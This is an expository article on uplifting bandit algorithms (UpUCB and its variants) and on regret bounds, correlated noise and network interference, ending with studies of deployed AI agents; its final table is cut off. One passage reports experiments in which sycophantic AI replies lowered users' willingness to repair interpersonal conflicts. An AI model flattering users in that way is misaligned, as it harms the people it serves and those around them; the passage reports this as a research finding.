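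Their theorem also gives a minimum length for the initial phase. It applies to any strategy that, on every problem of the kind considered, takes the best action at least as often as random choice would. With ten actions, a gap of 0.2 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, such a strategy takes each worse action in at least 5% of the first 625 rounds on average, so its expected regret is at least 45% of the largest possible. With a standard deviation of 100, the same holds for the first 62,500 rounds. The noisier total can therefore keep regret high long before the millions of rounds at which Proposition 1 becomes informative, but neither result guarantees that UpUCB (bl) does well before then.

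### What the learner cannot do without

Hsieh and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show how much regret is unavoidable. These apply to consistent algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem with 1-sub-Gaussian noise. The condition excludes strategies such as always taking action 1, which has no regret if action 1 is best.

According to their Proposition 3, for any choice of gaps and numbers of affected variables, there is a problem on which a consistent algorithm's expected regret, divided by ln T, is eventually at least

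Σₐ 2L(a)² / Δ(a).

This lower bound holds even if the algorithm knows the baseline distribution and which variables each action affects. Setting δ = 1/T in Proposition 1 gives an upper bound on expected regret with a main term of 16L(a)² ln T / Δ(a). The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of eight, and no consistent algorithm can improve on the L² rate in the worst case.

The proof uses a problem in which all the variables an action affects share the same noise and all the others are constant, so observing ten affected variables reveals no more about the noise than observing one. Before the learner can stop trying an action that has a gap of 0.2 and affects ten variables, it must rule out that the true mean of each is slightly more than 0.02 higher than it appears, which would make the action the best one. Distinguishing a shift of 0.02 from noise with a standard deviation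 of 1 takes about 5,000 ln T trials. If the action affects all 100 variables, a shift of just over 0.002 in each would make it the best, and ruling that out takes about 500,000 ln T trials.

Proposition 2 covers three changes to the model, any one of which brings back a lower bound of Σₐ 2m²/Δ(a).

When every action affects all m variables, L(a) = m in Proposition 3. The redefined reward then has no unaffected variables to leave out, so it is as noisy as the total.

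**The learner sees only the total reward.** In the proof, all m variables share the same noise, including those the action doesn't affect. The total therefore has noise with a standard deviation of m, and knowing which variables the action affects doesn't help. If the learner saw the variables separately, it could read the noise off an unaffected one and subtract it.

**The learner has no prior knowledge of what the actions do.** Even if it sees every variable, it must collect enough data to rule out that an action raises all 100 of them by 0.002, when the action may affect only ten. A complete list of the affected variables can restore the L² rate, but so can an upper limit on their number.

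Earlier work on causal bandits found a different use for variables that a learner sees after acting. In *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016), a farmer can control only one of temperature, a soil nutrient or moisture each season, but sees all three along with the crop yield. If each factor varies independently, the farmer can learn from a naturally warm season what heat lamps would have achieved. The farmer can therefore spend half the seasons observing and the rest testing conditions that rarely occur naturally.

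With N factors, the simple regret of standard methods is at least of order √(N/T). The method of Lattimore and colleagues guarantees this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, with N replaced by a number that can be smaller and is 2 if every factor is equally likely to be high or low. Simple regret is the gap of the one action the learner recommends at the end, so this guarantee does not limit what the farmer loses while experimenting.

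### What lower bounds in the limit leave out

The lower bounds of Hsieh and colleagues describe regret as T goes to infinity, and for smaller T they can exceed the largest possible regret. In the example with ten actions, 9,000 ln T exceeds it until about 600,000 rounds. With L = m, the corresponding bound of 900,000 ln T exceeds it until about 82 million rounds.

Garivier and colleagues show the same thing by simulating Thompson sampling on six actions with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. The algorithm's regret stays below the classical lower bound unless T is extremely large. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the problem to the definition of consistency, which allows an arbitrarily long period before regret starts to grow slowly.

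Hsieh and colleagues raise a related objection to their own result about prior knowledge. Because even a tiny change counts as an effect, two problems can have almost identical expected values and noise even though each action affects ten variables in one and 100 in the other. It seems unnatural that regret should differ by a factor of 100 between them. They attribute this to the asymptotic analysis and say the difference may be small over a realistic number of rounds. The lower bound therefore shows that no algorithm can learn the structure from data alone and keep the L² rate for ever, but a learner without the list may still do well in its first 10,000 rounds.

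### Correlated and independent noise

The rate contains L² because the sum of L perfectly correlated noises has a standard deviation of L, and the number of trials needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the noises are independent, the standard deviation is √L, and Hsieh and colleagues note that the lower bound in Proposition 3 then grows in proportion to L instead of L².

UpUCB (bl) doesn't gain from this automatically, because its index still contains L(a) full margins. If the designer knows the noises are independent, the algorithm can use √L(a) margins instead, and the same proof gives a bound with L(a) in place of L(a)². For normal noise with any known correlation, the variance of the sum replaces L(a)². The table applies this to the earlier example, assuming each variable has variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation.

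| Correlation | Variance of 10 affected variables | Variance of all 100 | Ratio | Rounds until the bound is useful, 10 variables | Rounds until the bound is useful, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 337,000 | 3.8 million |
| 0.1 | 19 | 1,090 | 57 | 663,000 | 46 million |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 3.8 million | 467 million |

With independent noise, counting only the affected variables reduces the bound by a factor of 10 instead of 100. But a correlation of 0.1 raises the factor to 57, because even weak correlation adds much more variance to 100 variables, which contain 4,950 pairs, than to ten, which contain 45. A shop whose customers all respond slightly to the weather therefore gains much more from leaving out unaffected customers than a shop whose customers are independent.

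Wrongly assuming that noises are independent can increase regret. If ten noises are perfectly correlated, the variance of their sum is ten times what it would be if they were independent. Fan and Glynn study a UCB algorithm built for normal rewards with a given variance. They prove that if the best action's variance is larger than the given one, expected regret can grow as a power of T instead of logarithmically, and the power approaches 1 as the variance increases. Correlation between successive rounds has a similar effect, for example when one good week for sales tends to follow another. The full margin of UpUCB (bl) protects against any correlation between variables in the same round, but the proof requires noise to be independent from round to round.

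A learner could instead estimate the correlations as it goes. Researchers have studied this for semi-bandits, in which the learner picks several items per round and sees the result of each one. *Combinatorial semi-bandit with known covariance* (Degenne and Perchet, 2016) describes the same difference between the two extremes. With d items and k picks per round, the lower bound on regret is of order d ln T / Δ for independent rewards and dk ln T / Δ in general. The paper's own results cover the cases in between when the learner knows the correlations.

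Later algorithms do not require the covariances in advance. *Covariance-adapting algorithm for semi-bandits with application to sparse rewards* (2026) estimates them from the data, and *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) also treats them as unknown. The bound in *Towards Efficient and Optimal Covariance-Adaptive Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2024) adds up only the positive covariances, so it does not get tighter when others are negative, as when a customer who buys more of one brand buys less of another.

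These results do not apply directly to the uplifting bandit. Hsieh and colleagues show how to rewrite their model as a semi-bandit when the learner knows which variables each action affects, but the standard semi-bandit analysis then gives a bound of order (m² + mKL) ln T / Δ, which again depends on m. In the example, m² + mKL is 20,000, while KL² is 1,000.

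## Learning when the baseline or the affected variables are unknown

UpUCB (bl) needs to know every customer's baseline purchases and which customers each promotion affects. Hsieh and colleagues concede that this is "not always realistic" and drop the requirements one at a time. Without the baseline, a learner keeps the L² rate and loses only a constant factor in most cases. If it doesn't know which customers are affected, it needs some other knowledge of the effects to reach the L² rate, because the lower bounds rule out that rate for a learner that knows nothing about them.

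### Learning the baseline while acting

If the shop knows which customers each promotion affects, it can learn the baseline even if it runs a promotion every week. The email affects only customers 1 and 2, so in email weeks customers 3, 4 and 5 buy what they would have bought with no promotion. Free delivery affects only customers 3 and 4, so free-delivery weeks show the baseline for customers 1, 2 and 5.

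UpUCB, the algorithm for this case, pools all the rounds in which the chosen action did not affect variable i. From these n₀(i) rounds it computes an average μ̂₀(i) and a margin c₀(i) = √(2 ln(1/δ′) / n₀(i)). The index of action a is then

τ(a) = Σᵢ {[μ̂ₐ(i) + c(a)] − [μ̂₀(i) + c₀(i)]},

where the sum covers the variables that a affects. If every action affects some variable, its baseline never shows. The algorithm then subtracts zero for it under every action, which leaves the comparison between actions unchanged. The shop could instead set aside weeks without any promotion, but it would need many of them, and each one costs regret.

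Unlike UpUCB (bl), UpUCB needs separate records for each customer. It also relies on a baseline that stays the same over time. If the shop sends emails mostly in winter and offers free delivery mostly in summer, UpUCB will compare customer 1's winter purchases with a summer baseline. Hsieh and colleagues expect that existing bandit methods for changing rewards would solve this, but they do not test those methods.

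### Why UpUCB subtracts an upper bound

UpUCB subtracts the upper confidence bound on the baseline, so its index can be lower than the true uplift. A standard UCB method would use an upper bound on the uplift, which requires subtracting the baseline's lower bound, μ̂₀(i) − c₀(i).

The reason is clearest when the better action has had bad luck. Suppose the shop has sent the email in 40 weeks and offered free delivery in 10. Free delivery really adds 3 items and the email adds 1, but by chance the estimated uplift from free delivery is only 0.5. As before, purchases have a standard deviation of 3, and the shop plans for 500 weeks with a 5% risk of error.

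| | Email | Free delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks tried so far | 40 | 10 |
| Estimated uplift | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Margin per customer, with the promotion | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| Margin per customer, baseline | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| Index if the shop subtracts lower bounds | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Index if the shop subtracts upper bounds | −3.7 | 5.1 |

Each promotion's weeks supply the other's baseline, so the baseline margin for one promotion is the other's own margin. If the shop subtracts the baseline's lower bound, both promotions get the same total bonus of 13.9 items, so the ranking depends only on the estimated uplifts and the shop keeps sending the email. If it subtracts the upper bound, the promotion with fewer weeks gets a bonus and the other gets a penalty, so the shop tries free delivery again.

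UpUCB can also be justified more generally, because it is optimistic about total reward, as UCB is. Adding the upper bounds on all m baselines to an action's index gives an ordinary upper confidence bound on that action's total reward, and the ranking does not change because the same amount is added for every action. Unlike UCB, UpUCB uses the same estimate of an unaffected variable for every action, so the uncertainty about that variable cancels.

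Hsieh and colleagues simulated both choices and found similar average regret when each used its best settings. The 95th percentile of regret over 100 runs, roughly the fifth-worst run, was much higher with lower bounds, which suggests that the lower-bound version gets stuck more often.

### What an unknown baseline costs

Theorem 1 of Hsieh and colleagues bounds the regret of UpUCB. Let a* be the best action and set δ′ = δ/(4KLT). With probability at least 1 − δ,

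regret ≤ Σₐ [8(L(a) + L(a*))² ln(4KLT/δ) / Δ(a) + Δ(a)].

The proof has three steps.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average that the algorithm uses stays within one margin of its true mean.
2. If the algorithm takes a worse action a, then τ(a) ≥ τ(a*). The baseline terms of variables that both actions affect cancel. Moving the other baseline terms across the inequality leaves an upper bound on what a yields on one side and an upper bound on what a* yields on the other. No upper bound exceeds its true mean by more than two margins, so Δ(a) ≤ 2L(a)c(a) + Σᵢ 2c₀(i), where the sum covers variables that a* affects and a does not.
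3. Every time the algorithm takes a, it also sees a baseline value for each of those variables. It therefore has at least as much data on their baselines as on a, so c₀(i) ≤ c(a). This gives Δ(a) ≤ 2[L(a) + L(a*)]c(a), which limits the number of times the algorithm can take a.

If every action affects L variables, the main term is four times the one for a known baseline. If the best action affects 50 variables and a worse one affects ten, the worse action's term is 36 times the one for a known baseline. If a affects every variable that a* affects, the sum over baselines in the second step is empty, and the limit on trials is the same as for a known baseline, apart from a slightly larger logarithm.

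### Knowing only how many variables an action affects

A shop may know that a promotion reaches at most 20 customers without knowing which ones. UpUCB-nAff (short for "number of affected") needs only such an upper limit, L. The version with a known baseline calculates each action's index as follows.

1. For each variable, it computes the interval μ̂ₐ(i) ± c(a). If the baseline μ₀(i) lies outside the interval, it marks the variable as affected.
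2. It gives each variable an individual index, μ̂ₐ(i) + c(a) − μ₀(i), which is an upper bound on that variable's uplift.
3. If it has marked fewer than L variables, it fills the remaining places with the unmarked variables that have the highest individual indices.
4. It adds up the individual indices of the marked variables and the fillers.

The algorithm needs the first step because adding up the L highest individual indices would leave out harmful effects. The email adds 2 items to customer 1's purchases and takes 1 from customer 2's. With L = 2 and plenty of data, the two highest indices belong to customer 1 and to someone the email does not affect. The shop would estimate an uplift of 2 when the true figure is 1, and more data would not correct the error. Marking customer 2 as affected includes the loss in the sum.

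The fillers make the index slightly larger than necessary. An unmarked variable's baseline is inside the interval, so its individual index is between 0 and 2c(a). Up to L affected variables and L fillers can each add an error of up to 2c(a), so the index exceeds the true uplift by at most 4Lc(a), compared with 2L(a)c(a) when the list is known. Doubling the error quadruples the number of trials needed, so the constant 8 in the bound becomes 32.

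If the baseline is unknown too, the algorithm has no μ₀(i) to compare with and cannot identify baseline rounds to pool. UpUCB-nAff instead uses the action it has taken most often as a stand-in for the baseline. Two actions that each affect at most L variables can differ in at most 2L of them, so the effects are still sparse relative to the stand-in. The algorithm marks a variable if its intervals under the two actions don't overlap, adds fillers up to a total of 2L, and sums the differences between the two upper bounds. The stand-in has the most data, so its margins are never wider than those of the action it is compared with.

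Theorem 2 covers both versions. With δ′ = δ/(2KmT), the main term for each worse action is αL² ln(2KmT/δ) / Δ(a), where α is 32 if the baseline is known and 512 if it is not. The larger constant comes from adding the errors on both sides of the comparison, which gives Δ(a) ≤ 16Lc(a).

The constant of 512 in the bound for UpUCB-nAff removes much of its advantage over ordinary UCB, whose main term is 8m² ln(2KT/δ) / Δ(a). Ignoring the logarithms, the UpUCB-nAff bound is lower only if L is less than m/8, or less than m/2 when the baseline is known. With 100 variables and an unknown baseline, this means at most 12 affected variables.

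### Knowing the smallest effect

A designer who does not know how many variables an action affects may still know a minimum effect η, meaning that the action changes the mean of a variable by at least η or not at all. (Hsieh and colleagues write Δ_up for η.) Enough trials will then separate the affected variables from the others.

The number of trials needed is

N₀ = (8/η²) ln(1/δ′), rounded up.

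After N₀ trials the margin is at most η/2, so with high probability the average of an unaffected variable is less than η/2 from its baseline and the average of an affected one is more than η/2 away. For δ′ = 10⁻⁹, each action needs 664 trials if the minimum effect η is 0.5, and 16,579 if it is 0.1. A shop that runs one promotion a week would need almost 13 years to run the same promotion 664 times.

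UpUCB-iLift, short for "individual uplift", starts by including all m variables in each action's index and switches to a shorter list once it has taken that action N₀ times. It may stop taking a bad enough action long before then. The simplest alternative, taking every action N₀ times and then running UpUCB (bl) with the resulting lists, wastes trials on actions that are obviously bad.

Theorem 3 gives the result for a known baseline. The main term for each worse action is

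8 B(a)² ln(2KmT/δ) / Δ(a),

where B(a) is the ratio Δ(a)/η, raised to L(a) if it is smaller than that and lowered to m if it is larger than that. In the running example, with 100 variables, ten of them affected, and a gap of 0.2, the bound is as good as with a full list if the minimum effect is at least 0.02. For smaller effects it gets worse, and at 0.002 or below it offers no improvement over ordinary UCB. A designer who also knows L can combine the two methods, and B(a) then never exceeds L.

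Learning without the baseline requires a stricter assumption. Without it, the learner cannot tell whether two discounts raise a product's sales by the same amount or have no effect on them. Hsieh and colleagues therefore assume that whenever an action affects a variable, the variable's mean under that action differs by at least η from its mean under every other action. This assumption fails if two promotions affect the same customer equally, which could easily happen with discounts of similar size.

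Under this assumption, UpUCB-iLift works in two phases. It first takes all remaining actions in turn, dropping any whose total reward is clearly too low, until it has taken each survivor (32/η²) ln(1/δ′) times. That is four times as many trials as with a known baseline, or 2,653 for an effect of 0.5. If a variable's intervals under two surviving actions overlap, the algorithm treats the variable as unaffected by either action. In the second phase, it runs UpUCB with the resulting lists of affected variables. The first phase takes actions in turn because a UCB algorithm could take a good action too rarely to identify which variables that action affects.

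Theorem 4 has the same form as Theorem 3, except that B(a) is 2Δ(a)/η, clipped to the range from L(a) + L(a*) to 2m.

### Two simulated problems

Hsieh and colleagues compared versions of UpUCB and UpUCB-nAff with and without a known baseline against ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling on the total reward. They did not simulate UpUCB-iLift.

The first simulated problem has normally distributed noise, ten actions and 100 variables, and each action affects ten variables. The smallest gap is about 0.2, and each run lasts 100,000 rounds. Even with a known baseline and a full list of the affected variables, the bound for a problem of this size is uninformative before about 3.8 million rounds, so the theory does not cover these runs.

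The second problem uses the Criteo advertising data. Hsieh and colleagues drew 100,000 users, whose visits are the variables, and grouped them into 20 clusters. Each of the 20 actions shows adverts to one cluster. In each round, each user visits independently, with a probability equal to their cluster's average visit rate with or without adverts, depending on whether the action shows them. L is 12,654, the size of the largest cluster. The best action adds 143.5 visits per round and the next best adds 115.7, while four actions reduce visits. Each run lasts 1,000 rounds.

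In both problems, focusing on the uplift gave much lower regret than using the total reward. UpUCB did best, and knowing the baseline made almost no difference. This is unsurprising in the Criteo problem, where each action affects only one cluster, so the learner observes the baseline of the other 19 in every round. Not knowing the affected variables raised regret more, especially in the Criteo problem, where UpUCB-nAff had much higher regret than UpUCB.

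Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to the users' independence. When UpUCB adds up a fixed list of users, their random errors partly cancel. The visit rates imply a standard deviation of about 56 visits per round for all users together, and about 20 for the 1,630 users in the best cluster. UpUCB-nAff benefits much less because the extra users it includes are those whose averages happen to be high, so their errors add up. Using a single limit for all actions makes this worse, because for the best action UpUCB-nAff has to include at least 11,000 users whom the adverts do not affect. With a known baseline, it could use a separate limit for each action.

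When the minimum effect is small, identifying the affected users can take a very large number of trials. In the Criteo problem, one action affects 10,600 users but adds only 0.6 visits in total, or about 0.00006 per user. For δ′ = 10⁻⁹, UpUCB-iLift would need about 50 billion trials of that action to identify those users.

These results do not directly confirm the guarantees, because Hsieh and colleagues tuned how much each algorithm explores, trying a range of settings for 100 runs each and reporting the best one. In the first problem, the best values for the number that replaces ln(1/δ′) in the margins were between 2 and 5, whereas the theorems require about 17 to 22 for a 5% risk of error. In the Criteo problem, the best values were below 0.0001. Tuning every algorithm makes the comparison fair, but a shop could not find the right setting this way because it cannot repeat the same period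 100 times.

### Setting the limit too low or too high

A designer who uses UpUCB-nAff may set the limit L incorrectly. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on the first problem, where each action affects ten variables, by running the version with a known baseline with L set to 5, 8, 10 or 15.

With a limit of 15, the algorithm still learned which action was best, but it explored more and had higher regret. The regret bound grows with L², so it predicts an increase of up to 2.25 times. With a limit of 5, the algorithm failed at every exploration setting tested. A limit of 8 did no harm if the algorithm explored more, and one such combination had the lowest regret reported.

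The failure at 5 is permanent because the index may no longer be an upper bound. Suppose the best action raises ten variables by 0.1 each, for an uplift of 1, and another action has an uplift of 0.8. Early on, the algorithm has too little data to mark any of the ten variables, so it counts only five. The best action's index is then only guaranteed to be at least 0.5, so it may fall below the other action's uplift of 0.8. If the algorithm settles on the other action, it collects no more data on the best one and loses 0.2 in every later round.

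Setting the limit too high is therefore safer than setting it too low. The result for a limit of 8 is weak evidence for a lower limit, because finding the right amount of exploration took repeated runs on the same problem.

### What each algorithm needs

The table compares the algorithms on the running example, which has ten actions, 100 variables, ten affected variables per action, gaps of 0.2 and a 5% risk of error. The last column shows when each bound falls below the regret of taking a worse action in every round. The figures for UpUCB-iLift assume a minimum effect of at least 0.02.

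| Algorithm | Needs the baseline? | What it must know about effects | Main term, divided by ln T / Δ(a) | Rounds until the bound is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpUCB (bl) | Yes | Which variables each action affects | 8L(a)² | 3.8 million |
| UpUCB | No | Which variables each action affects | 8[L(a) + L(a*)]² | 19 million |
| UpUCB-nAff (bl) | Yes | A limit L on their number | 32L² | 20 million |
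| UpUCB-nAff | No | A limit L on their number | 512L² | 349 million |
| UpUCB-iLift (bl) | Yes | A minimum effect η | 8 × (Δ(a)/η, kept between L(a) and m)² | 4.7 million |
| UpUCB-iLift | No | A minimum difference η between actions | 8 × (2Δ(a)/η, kept between L(a) + L(a*) and 2m)² | 20 million |
| Ordinary UCB | No | Nothing | 8m² | 467 million |

Without a baseline, UpUCB-nAff gains little over ordinary UCB here, at least in theory. Good baseline records reduce the wait from 349 million rounds to 20 million, so a designer who can get them should do so before relying only on a limit on the number of affected variables.

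### Choosing whom to treat

All of these algorithms choose from a short list of fixed actions, but a marketer often has to pick a few people from a crowd that changes every day. If the marketer can treat ten of 100 people, there are about 17 trillion selections, too many to try one by one.

Hsieh and colleagues extend their approach to this case with C2UpUCB, where "C2" stands for "contextual combinatorial". The algorithm learns from people's features, such as their past purchases, so it can use data from one person to make predictions about another. In each round, it calculates upper bounds on each person's outcome with and without treatment, and subtracts the second from the first. It then treats the L people with the largest differences, regardless of what each costs to treat. If there are several treatments, it first picks the most promising one for each person.

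The list of affected variables is already known here, because the action affects exactly the people it treats. This is true only if there are no spillovers, which Hsieh and colleagues assume.

Theorem 5 bounds the regret when outcomes are linear in d features and the noise is independent across people. With q treatments, the bound is of order

√(max(d, L) · d · q · L · T),

ignoring logarithms. The size of the crowd, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so choosing ten people from 10,000 has almost the same guarantee as choosing ten from 100. Independence matters because the algorithm learns the untreated outcome from nearly everyone in every round. If their noise were correlated, the proof would allow regret to be √m times larger. With a known baseline, m disappears from the bound altogether.

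Hsieh and colleagues tested C2UpUCB on Criteo data, treating ten of 100 users in each round to maximise visits. They used logistic models to predict the probability of a visit from a user's features. The models fitted the original data poorly because only 4% of users visited, so they resampled the data to raise the rate to 25%. The models also supplied the missing outcome whenever the algorithm's choice differed from Criteo's.

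Two methods did badly throughout. One treated the users with the highest estimated uplifts and never explored. The other explored but ranked users by their outcome with treatment, ignoring the baseline. C2UpUCB did better than both, so exploring and accounting for the baseline each helped.

C2UpUCB's advantage over ε-greedy, which treats some users at random, was less clear. C2UpUCB had much lower regret when the logistic models generated every outcome, but that test favours it because its model of the users is then exactly right. The two methods earned similar rewards when real outcomes replaced the generated ones wherever possible.

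Unexpectedly, C2UpUCB sometimes did better when it was not given the baselines. Users with high baselines in this dataset often had high uplifts as well. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that an algorithm given the baselines avoided these users at first, because it subtracted a large baseline before it had much evidence of a large effect, and so took longer to identify them as the best users to treat.

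## Testing whether an action affects only a few variables

The L² guarantees require an action to leave every variable outside its list exactly as it was. Real actions may change many of those variables slightly, and changes that are individually too small to notice can together make a worse action look best.

### What small ignored effects cost

Suppose a shop tracks 100 customers, and each customer's weekly purchases have a standard deviation of 1. The shop believes that each of two promotions affects only ten customers. Promotion A adds 1.2 items in total across its ten customers, and promotion B adds 1.0 across a different ten. But A also irritates the 90 customers who cannot use it, and each of them buys 0.005 fewer items. That is a loss of 0.45 items in total, so A's true uplift is 0.75, which is 0.25 less than B's.

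UpUCB (bl) leaves those 90 customers out of A's index. More data only narrow the margin around 1.2, so the algorithm eventually chooses A in almost every round. It loses 0.25 items each time, or about 25,000 over 100,000 rounds. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that small effects on supposedly unaffected variables add regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the size of the effects.

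Learning the baseline from the data does not solve the problem. The baseline for B's ten customers would then come from A's rounds, which raises B's estimated uplift only from 1.0 to 1.05. An ordinary UCB algorithm that uses total sales must explore more but eventually settles on B, because the total includes all 100 customers.

### Auditing the total

The shop could look for the error by checking the 90 customers one at a time. Even if it knows a customer's baseline exactly, a shift of 0.005 reaches the usual 5% significance threshold, 1.96 standard errors, only after about

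(1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 154,000

rounds of promotion A. With 90 separate tests, the shop should also expect four or five false alarms. A threshold strict enough to prevent most of these raises the requirement to about 477,000 rounds.

Testing the sum over all 90 customers can be much faster than testing each customer separately. The sum shifts by 0.45. If the customers' noise is independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5, and the shift reaches significance after about 1,700 rounds. If the noise is perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 90 and summing doesn't help.

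| Correlation between customers | Standard deviation of the sum | Rounds until a shift of 0.45 is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 29.8 | 16,900 |
| 1 | 90 | 154,000 |

These figures give the shop only an even chance of detecting the shift. An 80% chance takes about twice as many rounds. If the shop has to estimate the baseline from an equally large control group, each group needs twice as many rounds again. But a control group can also help by removing shared noise. If the shop runs A in one town and no promotion in a similar town during the same weeks, subtracting one town's total from the other's removes the effect of bad weather that cuts purchases equally in both.

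The shop can therefore audit its model by measuring the difference in total purchases between the action and control groups, then subtracting the uplift the model predicts. If the model is right, the remainder averages zero. Here it averages 0.75 − 1.2 = −0.45.

The audit measures the error that affects regret, but it doesn't test whether L is correct. If A raised purchases by 0.005 for 45 of the 90 customers outside L and lowered them by 0.005 for the other 45, it would affect all 100 customers, but the remainder would be zero and the shop would still rank the promotions correctly.

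A remainder close to zero is reassuring only if the shop has measured it precisely. After 400 rounds with independent noise and a known baseline, the 95% confidence interval is still about ±0.93, too wide to rule out a loss of 0.45. In the model, A beats B by 0.2, so the shop needs to know the difference between their remainders to within about 0.2. That takes 17,300 rounds of each promotion, while comparing the two totals directly, with no assumption about who is affected, takes 19,200. For a single pair of actions, checking the assumption therefore takes almost as many rounds as doing without it. The check is more worthwhile if its result carries over to other actions, for example if testing a few discounts lets the shop predict the result for the next hundred.

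Testing individual variables is still useful for finding the source of an unexpected effect. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) tests whether each variable's relationship to its direct causes differs between two datasets. If an email brings more visits to a website, and visits lead to purchases at the usual rate, this test should flag visits but not purchases. Both variables count towards L, so a designer who used only this test would set L too low.

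### When one person's treatment affects another

An audit needs a control group that the action does not reach. Suppose viewers of an advert and their friends would each buy 10 items without it. The viewers buy 12 after seeing the advert and recommend the product to their friends, who then buy 11. Comparing the two groups suggests an effect of 1 item, although the advert led the viewers to buy 2 more and the friends 1 more. Wang, Bastani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to target with network interference* that spillovers can also be negative, as when someone shares a digital subscription and friends have less reason to buy their own. The comparison then overstates the effect, as it did when priority delivery made other customers' parcels late.

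The shop can avoid this by using customers in a distant town as the control group. It can also give everyone the promotion in some weeks and nobody in others. The second design captures spillovers between customers, but it gives a wrong estimate if the effect of one week's promotion lasts into the next.

When spillovers are unavoidable, a learner can try to model them, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. A shop with 100 products has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of discounts. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each product's sales depend on the discounts for at most s products, including itself. If s is 4, only 2⁴ = 16 combinations matter for any one product. A random set of discounts tests one of those 16 for every product, so the shop learns about all its products at once.

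The algorithm sets discounts at random for a fixed number of rounds and fits a separate model to each product's sales. It then adds up the models and keeps the set of discounts with the highest predicted total. With two choices per product, the average regret per product over T rounds is at most of order (2ˢT)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, if the algorithm is told which products affect each other. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants too, this bound falls below the largest possible regret after 256 rounds if s is 4, and after about a million if s is 10. If the algorithm is given only the limit s, the bound grows by a factor of N^(1/3) for N products. With 100 products and s = 4, the 256 rounds become about 25,600.

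Jamshidi, Shahverdikondori and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph-Dependent Regret Bounds in Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, tighten the bound for known networks by a factor of between √N and N. A learner that knows nothing about the network, not even a limit like s, can assume that everyone affects everyone, but its regret bound then grows exponentially with N. They prove that any algorithm that matches this bound on every network, up to a constant factor, can improve on it by at most a constant factor on any network, however sparse. Like the lower bounds of Hsieh and colleagues, this means that a learner needs some prior knowledge of the structure. Even with that knowledge, finding the best combination of treatments can be computationally intractable.

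Wang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that spillovers add up. A discount that raises sales only while a competing product stays at full price would violate this assumption, because its effect depends on whether the competing product is also discounted. Under this assumption, their bounds no longer grow exponentially with s. The table gives worst-case regret summed over d people, ignoring constants and logarithms.

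| What the learner uses | Regret their algorithm guarantees | Regret no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total reward | – | d^(3/2)√T |
| Each person's outcome and the full network | d√(sT) | d√(sT) |
| Each person's outcome and how many people each treatment affects | ds√T | d√(sT) |
| Each person's outcome and the limit s | d(sT)^(2/3) | d√(sT) |

The first row applies to runs of more than d rounds. With 10,000 people and s = 4, the lower bound for a learner that observes only the total is 50 times the rate for a learner that is given the network. As in the uplifting bandit, observing each outcome separately makes fast learning possible.

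A small s does not guarantee a small L, because L limits how many people an action affects, while s limits how many people's treatments affect any one person. Wang and colleagues point out that their assumption allows for celebrities, who influence many people even though each follower listens to only a few others. There are at most ds links in total, so each person's treatment affects at most s people on average, but a celebrity's treatment could affect all d.

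Both Agarwal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also assume that noise is independent between units, which Hsieh and colleagues do not.

### A reply or a model update?

For a deployed AI system, L depends on what counts as the action. A chatbot's reply affects the user who reads it and perhaps a few people around them, but an update to the model changes the replies every user gets. If the service has a million users, the update may affect a million outcomes, so L is close to m and the L² bound loses its advantage.

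A reply can also affect people outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments that compared flattering replies with other replies about interpersonal conflicts. Flattery reduced participants' willingness to repair the conflict by 28% in a hypothetical chat and by 10% in a live one. The experiments measured intentions, not what happened to the other person, but a reward based only on the user's satisfaction would miss such an effect.

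Rewarding one reply during training changes parameters that determine the replies to everyone, so what look like many small, local decisions become one large one. Changing one reply while all others stay the same can have a very different effect from changing them all.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a game in which AI agents choose between two roads. When the agents had a shared forecast about the other agents, average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. An effect reward that held the other agents' choices fixed would credit an agent with 69 minutes for switching. If a developer used that reward to train a model shared by all the agents, the agents might all switch at once and crowd the other road.

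Testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of nine agents. In one condition, all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other, each saw a different number. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts, so only the grouping differed. Groups of Sol agents completed an average of 5.12 tasks when they shared a number and 7.25 when their numbers differed. Scoring each agent's choice separately would not have shown a developer why the averages differed. The effect varied by model, with Haiku agents all making the same choice in every condition.

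The same limitation applies to testing an update on 1% of users. The trial measures what the update does when the other 99% still have the old model. If users compete for road space, appointments or a reviewer's attention, the result may not hold once everyone has the update.

### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when people who share a limited resource each have their own AI agent. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and compared the separate agents with a single coordinator, one agent that ran the same model and served everyone. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

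| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a release | Value of merged code, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

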